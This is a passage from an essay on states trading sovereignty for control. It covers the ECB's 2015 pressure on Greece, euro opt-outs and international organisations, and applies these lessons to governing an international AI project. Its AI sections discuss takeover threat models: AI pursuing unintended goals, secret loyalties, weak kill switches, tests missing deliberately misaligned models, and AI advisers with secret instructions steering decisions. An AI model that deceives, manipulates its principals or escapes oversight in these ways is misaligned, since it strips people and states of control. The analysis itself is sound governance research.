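The formal rules on emergency lending favoured Greece. The ECB's *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), about an earlier case in Cyprus, says that the ECB "neither provides nor approves" such lending. The national central bank lends at its own risk, and the ECB's council can only object, by a two-thirds majority, that the lending interferes with monetary policy. In practice, the council set a ceiling on the lending. Greek banks' emergency borrowing rose from €66 billion in February to €87 billion in June as depositors withdrew their savings.

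Prime minister Alexis Tsipras announced on 27 June that Greeks would vote on the creditors' latest terms. The other euro countries refused to extend the loan programme, which was due to expire on 30 June. Both sides were using their own authority.

The next day the ECB kept the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks where it had been on 26 June, according to its *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). It did not take back any money already lent, but people were queuing at cash machines, and the banks would soon have run out of money without more lending. The decision took control of its banking system away from Greece without changing any Greek law or institution.

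On 29 June the government closed the banks, limited withdrawals to €60 a day per card and restricted transfers abroad. A Greek decree imposed these controls, so formally the government was exercising its authority. The controls even restored some interdependence sovereignty, since less money could now leave the country. But the government had not wanted to do any of this when it took office, and it had little choice once the ceiling stayed in place.

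Greeks voted on 5 July, and about 61% rejected the terms. Greece's authority was intact, since nobody interfered with the vote or disputed the result. The vote gave the government no more control, because it bound no one outside Greece, including the other euro countries, whose own voters would be guaranteeing the loans.

On 6 July the ECB again held the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks and adjusted its haircuts, the discounts that determine how much a bank can borrow against an asset. The ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) explains that the banks' collateral depended heavily on the Greek state's finances. The decision again took control from Greece without taking away any of its authority.

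Euro leaders reached an agreement on 13 July after all-night talks. Greece would get up to €86 billion in new loans. In return, it had to raise taxes, cut pension spending and transfer public assets to a privatisation fund, and it had to pass the first laws within days. It also promised to consult the creditors' institutions and agree with them on draft laws in the relevant areas before putting them to parliament. By Krasner's test, Greece lost authority at this point, because outsiders had gained a formal part in making its laws, much as foreign bondholders had in the Ottoman Empire's finances.

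Parliament passed the first laws on 15 July. The ECB raised the ceiling the next day, and the banks reopened on 20 July with most restrictions still in place. The last capital controls ended in 2019.

### Was the ECB pressing Greece?

The ECB's defenders have a reasonable case. A central bank may lend in an emergency only to solvent banks with good collateral, and the treaty forbids it to finance governments. Greek banks' assets would lose much of their value if the Greek state defaulted, which looked likely once the loan programme lapsed. The ECB could have cut the emergency lending, which would have closed the banks permanently, but it held the lending steady. Raising the limit would have meant lending more and more to banks in a country that might soon leave the euro, and the other members would probably have borne part of the loss.

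Critics reply that depositors were withdrawing money partly because they feared the ECB would stop lending, so its caution made the banks look weaker. They also point to the timing, since the lending limit stopped rising when Greece called a referendum and rose again once parliament had passed the laws its creditors demanded.

Both accounts can be true, since the ECB may have followed its rules in good faith and the effect on the Greek government would have been the same. I think the July agreement was closer to coercion than to contract, because refusing it would have left Greece worse off than in January, when its banks could still borrow on normal terms. Someone who instead compares refusal with Greece's position once the loan programme had expired could call the agreement a contract, since no country owed Greece another loan.

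Greece also had a seat on the body that set the ceiling, but one vote could not stop the others. Restricting a member's emergency lending requires a two-thirds majority. That should have made it hard to do, but the rule protects a country only if more than a third of the council votes with it.

### Staying out and getting out

Two countries negotiated exemptions when the EU agreed to create the euro. Under *Protocol (No 15) on certain provisions relating to the United Kingdom*, Britain did not have to join unless its government and parliament made a separate decision to do so. Denmark gave notice in November 1993 that it would not take part, and *Protocol (No 16) on certain provisions relating to Denmark* (2016) records its exemption. Danes rejected the euro in a 2000 referendum, by 53% to 47%.

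Denmark nevertheless ties the krone closely to the euro, so it is in the position the Netherlands was in before 1999. In early 2015 investors bought kroner heavily as the ECB prepared to buy bonds on a large scale. To hold the peg, Denmark's central bank cut its interest rate four times in under three weeks, to minus 0.75%. Denmark had no vote on the ECB policy that helped cause this. Danish voters seem to value being able to drop the peg, or having their own currency, more than a seat on the ECB's Governing Council.

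Sweden has no exemption from adopting the euro. It joined the EU in 1995, and the German legal scholar Siekmann notes that countries admitted later must adopt the currency as soon as they meet the entry conditions. Swedes rejected the euro in a 2003 referendum, by 56% to 42%, and their government avoids the duty to adopt it by deliberately failing one condition. A candidate must keep its currency within the limits of the exchange-rate mechanism for two years, and Sweden has never joined the mechanism, which it regards as voluntary. Sweden has thus given up the legal right to stay out of the euro but kept the practical ability to do so, the reverse of what happened to Greece.

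The treaty's provisions on monetary union include no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU, and under them a new member's conversion rate is fixed "irrevocably". A country can leave the EU altogether under Article 50, as Britain did, but Britain still had the pound. The practical obstacles to leaving the euro are probably larger than the legal one. To leave, Greece would have had to print a new currency in secret, and depositors who heard of the plan would have emptied the banks before the government could convert their savings. Its debts would still have been in euros, and harder to repay as the new currency lost value.

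Other states can also use the lack of an exit procedure as a threat. In July 2015 Germany's finance ministry suggested that Greece take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years, although no treaty provides for one. Eurozone leaders dropped the idea, but Greece negotiated knowing that its largest creditor had raised it.

### Bulgaria joins in 2026

Governments have continued to accept these terms since 2015. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria on 1 January 2026. According to Baez Seara and Deyanova, Bulgaria's central bank paid €101.9 million in capital to the ECB and transferred some of its foreign reserves. It now shares in the ECB's profits and may have to help cover its losses.

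Bulgaria gave up less control than most countries when it adopted the euro. It had tied the lev to the German mark in 1997, after a banking collapse and hyperinflation, and kept the peg when the euro replaced the mark. The Sofia Globe's *ECB President* gives the lev's conversion rate as 1.95583 to the euro. This is the same as the mark's rate because a new lev, introduced in 1999, was worth exactly one mark. For more than 28 years, Bulgaria followed monetary policy set in Frankfurt without a vote, under rules that left its central bank almost no discretion, whereas its governor now votes at the ECB in most months.

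Most countries that have joined the euro since 2007 had also tied their currencies to it or managed them closely against it, while Sweden, Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, whose currencies float, have stayed out. This pattern fits the idea that governments give up authority more readily when they have already lost control. But the entry conditions may explain part of it, since a country with a stable peg easily meets the exchange-rate test.

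A government's decision to join the euro does not show that its citizens agree. *Bulgaria is 21st member of euro area* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that the country joined amid public fears of inflation, which, together with anger about corruption, had brought down its government in December. Krasner observes that newer EU members never got the choice Britain and Denmark had to stay out of the euro, because the older members offered a single package and accepting it was better than rejecting it.

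### What a vote and a supply would mean for AI

Much like the Netherlands before the euro, countries that run their public services on American AI have full legal authority but little influence over the decisions that affect them. For them, a vote in an AI project could be worth more than a right to train frontier models that they can't afford to use. But the euro's example supports this only where the vote can change the result. No government has a majority at the ECB, whereas the US would have 52% of the votes in MacAskill's project and could decide licences alone. The other founders would be present for those decisions but would still have to follow the US, as the Dutch followed the Bundesbank.

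Germany's choice suggests another way to reassure a leading state. It accepted a small share of the votes because the treaty fixed the European Central Bank's purpose and independence in advance, and amending the treaty needs every member's consent. The US might similarly accept fewer votes if a treaty fixed the AI project's safety rules and security standards. The comparison is limited, because Germany did not give up a military advantage with the mark.

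Draghi also argues that institutions with a goal and some discretion work better than fixed rules, because rules can't adapt to unforeseen events and governments have often ignored them. He reports that EU countries substantially carry out less than 10% of the Union's yearly recommendations on economic reform. A fixed compute threshold would also fail to adapt, since better training methods will make it obsolete. An agency could adjust the threshold, but its members would then have to trust its judgement, and Greece's experience shows that this can harm them.

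The ECB put pressure on Greece by no longer increasing the supply of money while demand was rising, without taking away any of the country's rights or money. An AI project could press a member in the same way by capping its use of the models at last month's level when its hospitals and tax offices needed more. The project could cite security or a shortage of chips. It might be sincere, but if it weren't, the member would have trouble proving it.

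A supermajority rule for restricting a member's access would protect that member only against a narrow majority, as Greece found. A guaranteed minimum supply, with a quick appeal to a court, would offer more protection. So would letting each member run a copy of the models in its own data centres, which would resemble having a national printing press. But each additional copy would make it harder to keep the weights secure and to stop members from using them in ways the others have forbidden. The project's designers would have to decide how much leverage over members to give up to make them more independent, and a state that expects to be outvoted should want that settled before it joins.

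## If the AI project became stronger than its member states

The European Central Bank could put pressure on Greece because the EU treaties gave it control of the money supply, but an international AI project might acquire power that no treaty gave it. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

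The argument assumes that developers can get AI to do reliably what they intend. The obvious candidate to decide whom the AI obeys is the project's governing board, which would then control how the AI and its successors behave. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might get so far ahead that no state could resist it. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and sabotage any rival's attempt to catch up. States would keep their powers only as long as the project let them. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

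MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research enough that years of progress take months or less, is fairly likely. Whether it would produce a world government depends on how fast progress becomes, how long the rapid phase lasts, and how far the project can get without outsiders. If each advance needed a new generation of chips, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could still stop the project. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows how these conditions will turn out, and they also list a much less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

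History gives some support to the possibility that the project would not control its member states even if it became stronger than them. The US had the only atomic bombs for four years and still could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. A country with a large lead does not automatically control others, and may not want to. But a superintelligence might be able to run another country, not just threaten it as atomic bombs can.

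### A loss that no clause mentions

Members would still have ambassadors, parliaments and votes in the project, but they would no longer be able to enforce a decision if whoever directed the AI opposed it. The treaty would not mention this loss, because no member would have agreed to it.

| Who ends up directing the AI | How it might happen | Which states lose control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A two-thirds majority that includes most founders | The voting rules work as MacAskill intends | Outvoted members and all outsiders |
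| The US government | It seizes the project | Every other state |
| The company or officials running the project | They secretly train the AI to obey them | Every state, including the US |
| Nobody | The AI pursues goals its developers did not intend | Every state |

Poland was in a similar position during the Cold War, but Moscow had to post officers in Polish ministries and needed millions of Poles to go along with the system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating key state functions could reduce the human cooperation needed to seize or consolidate power. If police forces and ministries ran on the project's AI, a general strike might achieve much less than it did in Poland.

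The project might also never interfere, but a government might still avoid any decision that could annoy it. By Krasner's definition, the state would keep its Westphalian sovereignty, since no outsider would be exercising authority inside it. Finland was in a milder version of this position during the Cold War. It had free elections and no Soviet officers in its ministries, but its governments took great care not to provoke Moscow. Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty do not distinguish well between states that could be overruled but haven't been and states that could not be.

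### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The developers' own figures suggest that AI does a large and growing share of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the most recent ones. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. The share of its research and development that AI led, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

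These figures measure activity, using definitions each company chooses for itself, and more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. A better indicator, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found in November that internal AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. That is a big change, but far from compressing years into months. People still choose the general direction of research and decide when to release a model.

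Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out whether the process could sustain itself. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that better AI would keep speeding up progress even if developers added no people or chips. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

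They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year and they assume that research effort has too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

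The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues have suggests a return of about 9% per point. Anthropic's leading model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably lower.

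This is a rough calculation from one company's survey, and an average over the whole period does not show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Chan and colleagues are more worried. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

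Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast AI would progress after it had taken over all AI research, which depends on the same return to research. If the return is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows because new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Earlier studies put the return between 1.2 and 1.9, and in that range Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

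That calculation assumes that nothing else gets in the way. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more. Good data may run short, and some tasks may resist automation. Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

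Progress might also accelerate only in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. An AI that was superhuman only at software couldn't run an economy or equip an army, so the project wouldn't become a world government. The project might still be able to break into any government's computers, and other states would then lose a good deal of control.

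In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These are different events, and Clark's could happen without an intelligence explosion. But MacAskill's interim treaty could last until 2045, so its designers can't safely assume that an explosion won't happen before then.

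### Would the safeguards still work?

The kill switches could still work just after an American takeover, because the AI would depend on the data centres. But the other founders would have to notice the takeover in time. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at frontier companies review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside those companies and leave most of the monitoring to other AI. A few days' delay might be enough for someone to copy the models to machines that the switches don't control.

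A founder might also hesitate to use its switch once its hospitals and power stations relied on the project's AI. The switches don't exist yet. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments still need to build the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict advanced AI severely.

The split weights protect a model only until the project decrypts them to run it. A government that seized the data centres might not need the old weights, because if training efficiency kept tripling each year, it could train an equivalent model two years later with a ninth of the computing power. The researchers and their methods, which no founder can lock away, would matter more than the weights.

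Members' votes could still bind a project stronger than they are if the AI itself refused orders they hadn't approved. MacAskill's rule against an AI loyal to any one country is a step toward this. The AI would enforce this safeguard, which would become stronger as the AI did. But the members would have to trust the company that trained it. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A member such as New Zealand would therefore have no reliable way to check that the AI would obey the treaty rather than an American president.

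MacAskill and Hadshar give a calculation in favour of having several governments in charge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. This treats the leaders as independent, but a strong leader can bribe or threaten the others, and authoritarian politics tends to spread. The calculation also assumes that the voting rule really requires several governments to agree. Under the appended treaty, which could give the US two-thirds of the votes, the chance would go back up to 20%.

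The leaders would probably also rely on AI for advice. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Four founders with the legal power to block a decision might still vote for whatever the project's AI recommended.

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting weight to stay fixed, since a country might otherwise gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. They admit that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time. Correcting the weights would require renegotiating the treaty, probably with the country that benefited from them.

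The draft treaty schedules that renegotiation too late. The interim arrangement would end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI took over AI research and the pace rose tenfold within a year and a half, the remaining three and a half years would bring 35 years of progress at today's rate, even with no further speedup. MacAskill and Hadshar want to wait partly because people will know more by then and will have AI to help them design something better. But by then the weaker members would have much less to bargain with.

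MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an earlier deadline. An expert panel would confirm when AI had crossed a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. The US would then pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention. This timing is better because other countries could still threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. But a month is very short, even with AI helping the delegates, given that Intelsat's permanent treaty took about four years.

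The promises to outsiders are the weakest of these safeguards. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project has good reason to make them, because frightened countries might otherwise steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. That reason would disappear once the project could easily stop such attacks, and outsiders would have no way to make it keep its promises.

They also argue against giving every country a share of control. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies it by only about ten. They care about the number because more people bring a greater variety of moral views. But the argument gives India or Nigeria no assurance that the represented countries will respect their sovereignty.

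### Does a monopoly make this outcome more likely?

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of AI project to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. These powers only help if officials know what is happening inside the company, and Pistillo and colleagues say companies disclose information about AI's role in their research voluntarily and sporadically. Still, a company has no army, and a government could shut off the electricity to its data centres.

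No one has that kind of power over a national project run by the US. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, unless they got access to the models. MacAskill and Hadshar think such threats would be somewhat less likely to work against an international consortium, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, might be the country best placed to stop an American project, but in MacAskill's plan it would be a founding member.

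A monopoly would also block the spread of AI capabilities, which can act as a check on power. Chan and colleagues suggest that this spread could help preserve a balance between states, and the proposed treaties would prevent it by banning rival training, restricting chips and guarding the weights. If AI improves steadily, a rival a few months behind can keep the leader in check, and a monopoly would remove that rival. If the pace rises tenfold, a rival that stays four months behind will be more than three years behind by today's standards, so competition might not protect anyone even without a monopoly. A monopoly therefore makes the most difference if AI speeds up somewhat but not explosively.

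The monopoly might also slow progress down. One of Forethought's main reasons for wanting a monopoly is that a project without close competitors could pause for months at dangerous moments. But MacAskill accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. The monopoly would concentrate AI development in any case, but its effect on speed would depend on whether the members chose to pause.

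The case for joining differs by country. The US would give up some control by sharing a project that it could otherwise run alone. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that, without a consortium, the US government would take over a private project if it got close to AGI. A small founder like the Netherlands would then face a powerful American project in which it had no vote, so joining could well be its better option. The Dutch would have the most bargaining power before they committed their chipmaking machines, so they should insist that the safeguards be in place by then.

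A consortium could be worse for India than an American project, because the countries most able to restrain the US would be inside the consortium. India would have no founder's veto even if it joined.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban frontier training altogether, so no project could become stronger than its members. But the ban would have to keep up with better algorithms. MacAskill considers a scenario in which training becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A model that now takes 10^27 FLOP to train would then take 10^22, the level at which MIRI's inspectors would only start to require approval. A state that trained such a model in secret could gain the same advantage over the others as a consortium would, and the others would have no votes or kill switches to restrain it.

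## How often states have traded one kind of sovereignty for another

Most governments that joined an AI monopoly would give up some authority in the hope of gaining some control over AI that other countries build. States have made many bargains like this, but nobody has counted them all. Krasner acknowledged in a 2004 article that there was no complete data set even of breaches of Westphalian sovereignty, which are only one side of such bargains. Researchers have made partial counts, for different purposes and in different units.

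| What researchers counted | Period | Number | Voluntary or forced? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights agreements, global and regional | Up to the 1990s | About 50 | Voluntary |
| Countries that accepted rules protecting minorities | After the First World War | 33, or 14 by name | Mostly forced |
| Armed interventions to change another state's institutions | 1555–2000 | 198 | Forced |
| Economic sanctions over a state's human rights record or regime | 20th century | 33 of 106 sanctions cases | Forced |
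| Policy conditions in International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans | 1985–2014 | 55,465, in 131 countries | Voluntary on paper |
| Withdrawals from international organisations | 1914–2022 | 387 | Voluntary |

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless, since some are treaties, some are countries and some are single clauses in a loan.

### Forced changes

The figure of 198 interventions comes from the political scientist John Owen. According to *Changing state structures*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he counted cases in which a state used force to promote political institutions in another country, usually ones like its own. That is about one every two and a quarter years, but most fell in three periods of ideological conflict: the wars of religion up to 1648, the French Revolution and the reaction against it, and the years from 1917 to 1991. The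 targets were mostly unstable states in strategically important places, so the total does not show how often an ordinary state could expect an invasion. Philpott thought Krasner's evidence lacked that rate.

The same article gives two counts for the United States. One researcher found 22 military disputes between 1900 and 2009 in which the US aimed to change a foreign regime or government. Another found 33 interventions between 1898 and 1996 in which it explicitly promoted democracy. The second count is larger despite covering fewer years because the researchers used different definitions. Some of these cases probably overlap with Owen's 198.

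Interventions can be hard to count even in a single country. Krasner (1997) reports in *Pervasive Not Perverse* that American troops landed in Haiti eight times between 1867 and 1900. They returned in 1915 and 1994, for a total of at least ten, but he counts nine in his 2001 article. Another researcher could reasonably treat the early landings as one long policy.

The counts for minority rights differ by much more. In 2001 Krasner named 14 countries that accepted minority-rights provisions after the First World War, but in 2004 he wrote that some 33 had. Of the 14, four had lost the war, five were new or enlarged states, and five made declarations when they applied to join the League of Nations. The larger figure may include narrower agreements about particular regions.

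Some of the 14 accepted the rules willingly. Hungary wanted protection for Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and Czechoslovakia wanted to reassure its large German minority. The others mostly had to agree to get a state at all, and they repudiated the rules once it became clear that nobody would enforce them. The victors never accepted similar rules for their own minorities, such as the Irish in the United Kingdom or Black people in the United States.

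The sanctions figure includes failed attempts. Of the 106 cases, 17 were meant to protect human rights and 16 to remove a ruler or change a regime. Krasner classes these as coercion even if the target did not give in.

Cuba was forced to trade some kinds of sovereignty for another. The US occupied the island after defeating Spain in 1898, and in 1901 Congress set conditions for leaving. Cuba had to accept limits on its power to make treaties, grant the US a naval base and recognise an American right to intervene, and it reluctantly wrote these terms into its constitution. It gave up some international legal sovereignty and a good deal of Westphalian sovereignty in return for a government of its own, though American troops returned within a few years.

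### Sovereignty bargains

In *Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics* (1997), the political scientist Karen Litfin uses the term "sovereignty bargains" for deals in which states accept limits on their sovereignty in return for some benefit. She divides sovereignty into autonomy (a state's independence in making policy), control (its ability to bring about the results it wants) and legitimacy (its recognised right to make rules). A state can accept less of one to get more of another.

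Her main subject was the environment. Suppose a country signs a treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its government loses some autonomy, because it can no longer let its factories make those chemicals. It gains some control over how much ultraviolet radiation reaches its citizens, which it could not have achieved alone. Its legitimacy might rise if voters care about skin cancer, or fall if they think foreigners wrote the law.

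Litfin separates legitimacy from autonomy, which Krasner puts together under authority. After July 2015, the Greek parliament still had the recognised right to pass laws, but the government had promised to agree on drafts with its creditors first. In Litfin's terms, Greece kept much of its legitimacy and lost autonomy. An AI monopoly could similarly leave a member's technology ministry issuing regulations after the important decisions had moved elsewhere.

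Counting bargains her way would require three entries for every treaty, which the large data sets don't have. They mostly record formal rules, which show how much autonomy a state has signed away but little about what it gained.

### Voluntary bargains

Krasner's figure of about 50 human rights agreements counts each agreement once, however many states joined. By the time he wrote, more than 120 states had ratified the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. Several agreements let states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but he found that no state had ever used this right in a human rights case.

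The European Convention on Human Rights is one of the few conventions with a strong court. Between 1953 and 1990, the commission that screened complaints received 15,457 petitions, almost all from individuals, and rejected 14,636 as inadmissible. The court gave 251 judgments, fewer than two for every hundred petitions. But those judgments bound governments, so the convention probably accounts for a large share of the authority that states gave up through all 50 conventions.

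States sometimes join an international institution because they expect to give up little. *Changing state structures* describes research by Beth Simmons and Allison Danner on the International Criminal Court, which can prosecute a member's leaders without the government's permission. The states most likely to join were peaceful ones with accountable governments, which had little to fear from the court, and violent ones with weak institutions, whose leaders could use membership to show that they meant to stop fighting. Accountable governments that had been through civil wars were much less likely to join.

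A few states have handed over core functions. The US provides security for the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia under contract, and both are fully recognised states. In 2003 the government of the Solomon Islands was close to collapse after gangs had seized weapons and robbed the treasury, and it asked its neighbours for help. A mission led by Australia took over parts of the police, courts and financial administration. Its staff did not have to obey local law while on duty.

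The leaders of the Solomon Islands would have preferred to go on governing as before, but they no longer could. Their arrangement with Australia was still a contract by Krasner's test, because Australia had not caused the collapse.

### Conditions on IMF loans

The IMF lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, usually in return for changes to their policies. This is probably the most common way for a state to accept outside influence over its laws. The IMF also has some emergency loans without the usual conditions, and dozens of governments took them during the Covid-19 pandemic, so Krasner's 1997 statement that any state that borrows from the Fund is subject to such conditions is no longer quite true.

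The IMF's founders disagreed in 1944 about attaching conditions to its loans. The Europeans expected to borrow and wanted to protect their autonomy, while the US expected to lend and wanted supervision. The US then blocked almost all lending for several years, until the Fund's directors accepted the principle of conditional lending in 1950. That principle became part of the IMF's founding articles in 1969.

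*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (2016), by Alexander Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King, counts 55,465 conditions in the Fund's loan documents, a little over 400 per borrowing country over thirty years. But the count gives equal weight to a limit on the whole budget deficit and an instruction to publish a report. Krasner lists conditions on the number of government employees, on subsidies for food and petrol, and on taxes on beer and cigarettes. Governments can also miss a condition and still get the money if the Fund grants a waiver, so the total measures what they promised rather than what they did.

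Whether IMF loans are voluntary depends on the starting point used for comparison, as it did for Greece. A government that can't pay for imports may have no other lender. But the IMF usually didn't cause the shortage of money, and refusing the loan leaves the country where it already was, which is why Krasner classes these loans as contracts.

### Pooling and delegation, measured

The broadest data on the authority of international organisations is the Measure of International Authority, which Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) first published. For each organisation and each year, they look at who makes proposals and who takes the final decision in six areas:

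- admitting members
- suspending members
- changing the founding treaty
- setting the budget
- dealing with members that don't pay
- making policy.

An organisation scores higher on delegation if people who don't take instructions from member governments, such as its permanent staff, have a role in these decisions, or if it has a court that can settle disputes. It scores higher on pooling if governments can decide by majority, if the decision binds those that voted against it, and if national parliaments don't have to ratify it. In the chapter *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe and colleagues combine the answers into yearly scores.

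The latest edition, in *International authority* (Lenz, Haftel and colleagues 2023), covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2019 and corrects a coding error that affected some of the delegation scores in an earlier version.

Hooghe and Marks (2014) compared 72 organisations as they stood in 2010. Those with many members tended to have more delegation and more pooling. A likely reason is that unanimity becomes harder as more governments have a veto. Organisations with a broad range of policies had more delegation but less pooling, so governments seem willing to let officials prepare and manage a wide agenda as long as they can still block decisions. An AI monopoly would have a narrow task on paper, which should make majority voting easier to accept. If its AI later ran much of the economy, members would have agreed to majority voting on far more than they had expected.

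In *The International Authority Database*, Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021) built a separate measure of authority from seven functions that international organisations perform, such as making rules and monitoring whether members follow them. They found that authority is very uneven. The European Union has a lot, while the Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks, has little. Overall, organisations have less authority than their critics suggest. According to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, their authority has nevertheless grown, especially since the end of the Cold War.

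These scores measure authority rather than control, so they would miss much of what matters in an AI project. MacAskill's project would probably score high on pooling, even though the US would hold a majority by itself. The scores would also miss the kill switches. The ECB's power over Greek banks would barely affect an average for the whole European Union, and Intelsat is not among the 76 organisations.

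### How often states take authority back

If states regretted these bargains, they would probably leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news reports back to 1914 for departures and checked these against archives and other sources. They counted only departures from formal organisations, defined as those with at least three member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat.

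*Exiting an international organization*, published in Good Authority, reports 387 withdrawals in a data set of 534 organisations and 198 countries. The withdrawals involved 127 of the countries and only 90 of the organisations. There were three or four withdrawals a year, and the rate has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years although the number of organisations has grown. About half of the states that withdrew later came back. By some calculations, governments did not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave.

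Organisations with more authority did not lose members more often than weak ones. This is reassuring for the designers of an AI monopoly, who might worry that a strong body would drive its members out. The evidence is limited, though, because governments that would resent a strong organisation tend not to join it.

States were more likely to leave an international organization if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if their power was declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think a declining state has a reason to press its demands early, because its bargaining position will only get worse. The smaller founders of an AI project could face the same decline after AGI. But threatening to leave works only if the other members would be worse off without the state that left.

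In a 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals in general did not cause an organisation to end, but that the withdrawal of founding members could hasten its end. The departure of economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, often because it led to reforms or because the state returned. In MacAskill's project, the US would be a founder and by far the most powerful member. The finding about powerful states would be a poor guide to a US withdrawal, since the project could hardly survive if the US kept the company and the researchers.

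The data set also includes 101 suspensions, in which other members removed a state's rights. Almost 70% followed coups, serious election irregularities or similar setbacks for democracy. Nearly 80% of the suspended states returned. A country that depended on an AI project's models would find it harder to wait out a suspension.

Leaving a treaty that has no organisation of its own does not count, so North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is missing, though its earlier departure from the IAEA, in 1994, fits the definition. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the US would leave 66 international bodies, but only six are formal organisations in this sense. The US had previously withdrawn from 18 such organisations in its history, and never from more than two in a year, so leaving even six would be a sharp break with its past.

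### Refused bargains and unequal ones

Counts of treaties, members or withdrawals include only bargains that governments accepted. They omit the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union refused, although it would have been one of the largest transfers of authority in history.

Another refused bargain involved the six states that later founded Euratom. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army. France had proposed the idea, but its parliament refused to ratify the treaty in August 1954 and the project collapsed. Three years later the same six states agreed to common ownership of nuclear material, with an exemption for defence. A count of treaties in force would include their agreements on coal, steel, nuclear material and trade, but would miss their failed attempt to share an army.

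No list exists of the bargains that states have refused, so how often they accept is unknown. Governments also decide against proposing many treaties because they expect a refusal. The counts therefore overstate how willing states are to give up authority, probably most for large bargains, which have more opponents.

The other main weakness is that large and small bargains count the same. Britain's withdrawal from the European Union changed its trade, migration and courts, but it counts as one withdrawal. A US exit from the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which is on Trump's list, would also count as one. Weighting the cases would help, but the weights would depend on what each state values, since an inspector in a power station may be a nuisance to Belgium and a serious threat to Iran.

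### The nuclear, satellite and euro bargains compared

A closer comparison of a few large cases avoids some of these problems, though five cases can't establish a rate.

| Bargain | Authority given up | Control given up | What members received | How a state could leave | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, proposed 1946 | Management of dangerous atomic plants, and the veto on punishment | All independent work on bombs and bomb material | A share of peaceful technology and, at the end, no American bombs | Never settled | The Soviet Union refused |
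| Euratom, signed 1957 | Inspection, formal ownership of fuel, and some freedom to make nuclear agreements | Little over civil plants, none over weapons | Help in building a nuclear industry | Now under the EU's exit clause | Still in force; Britain left in 2020 |
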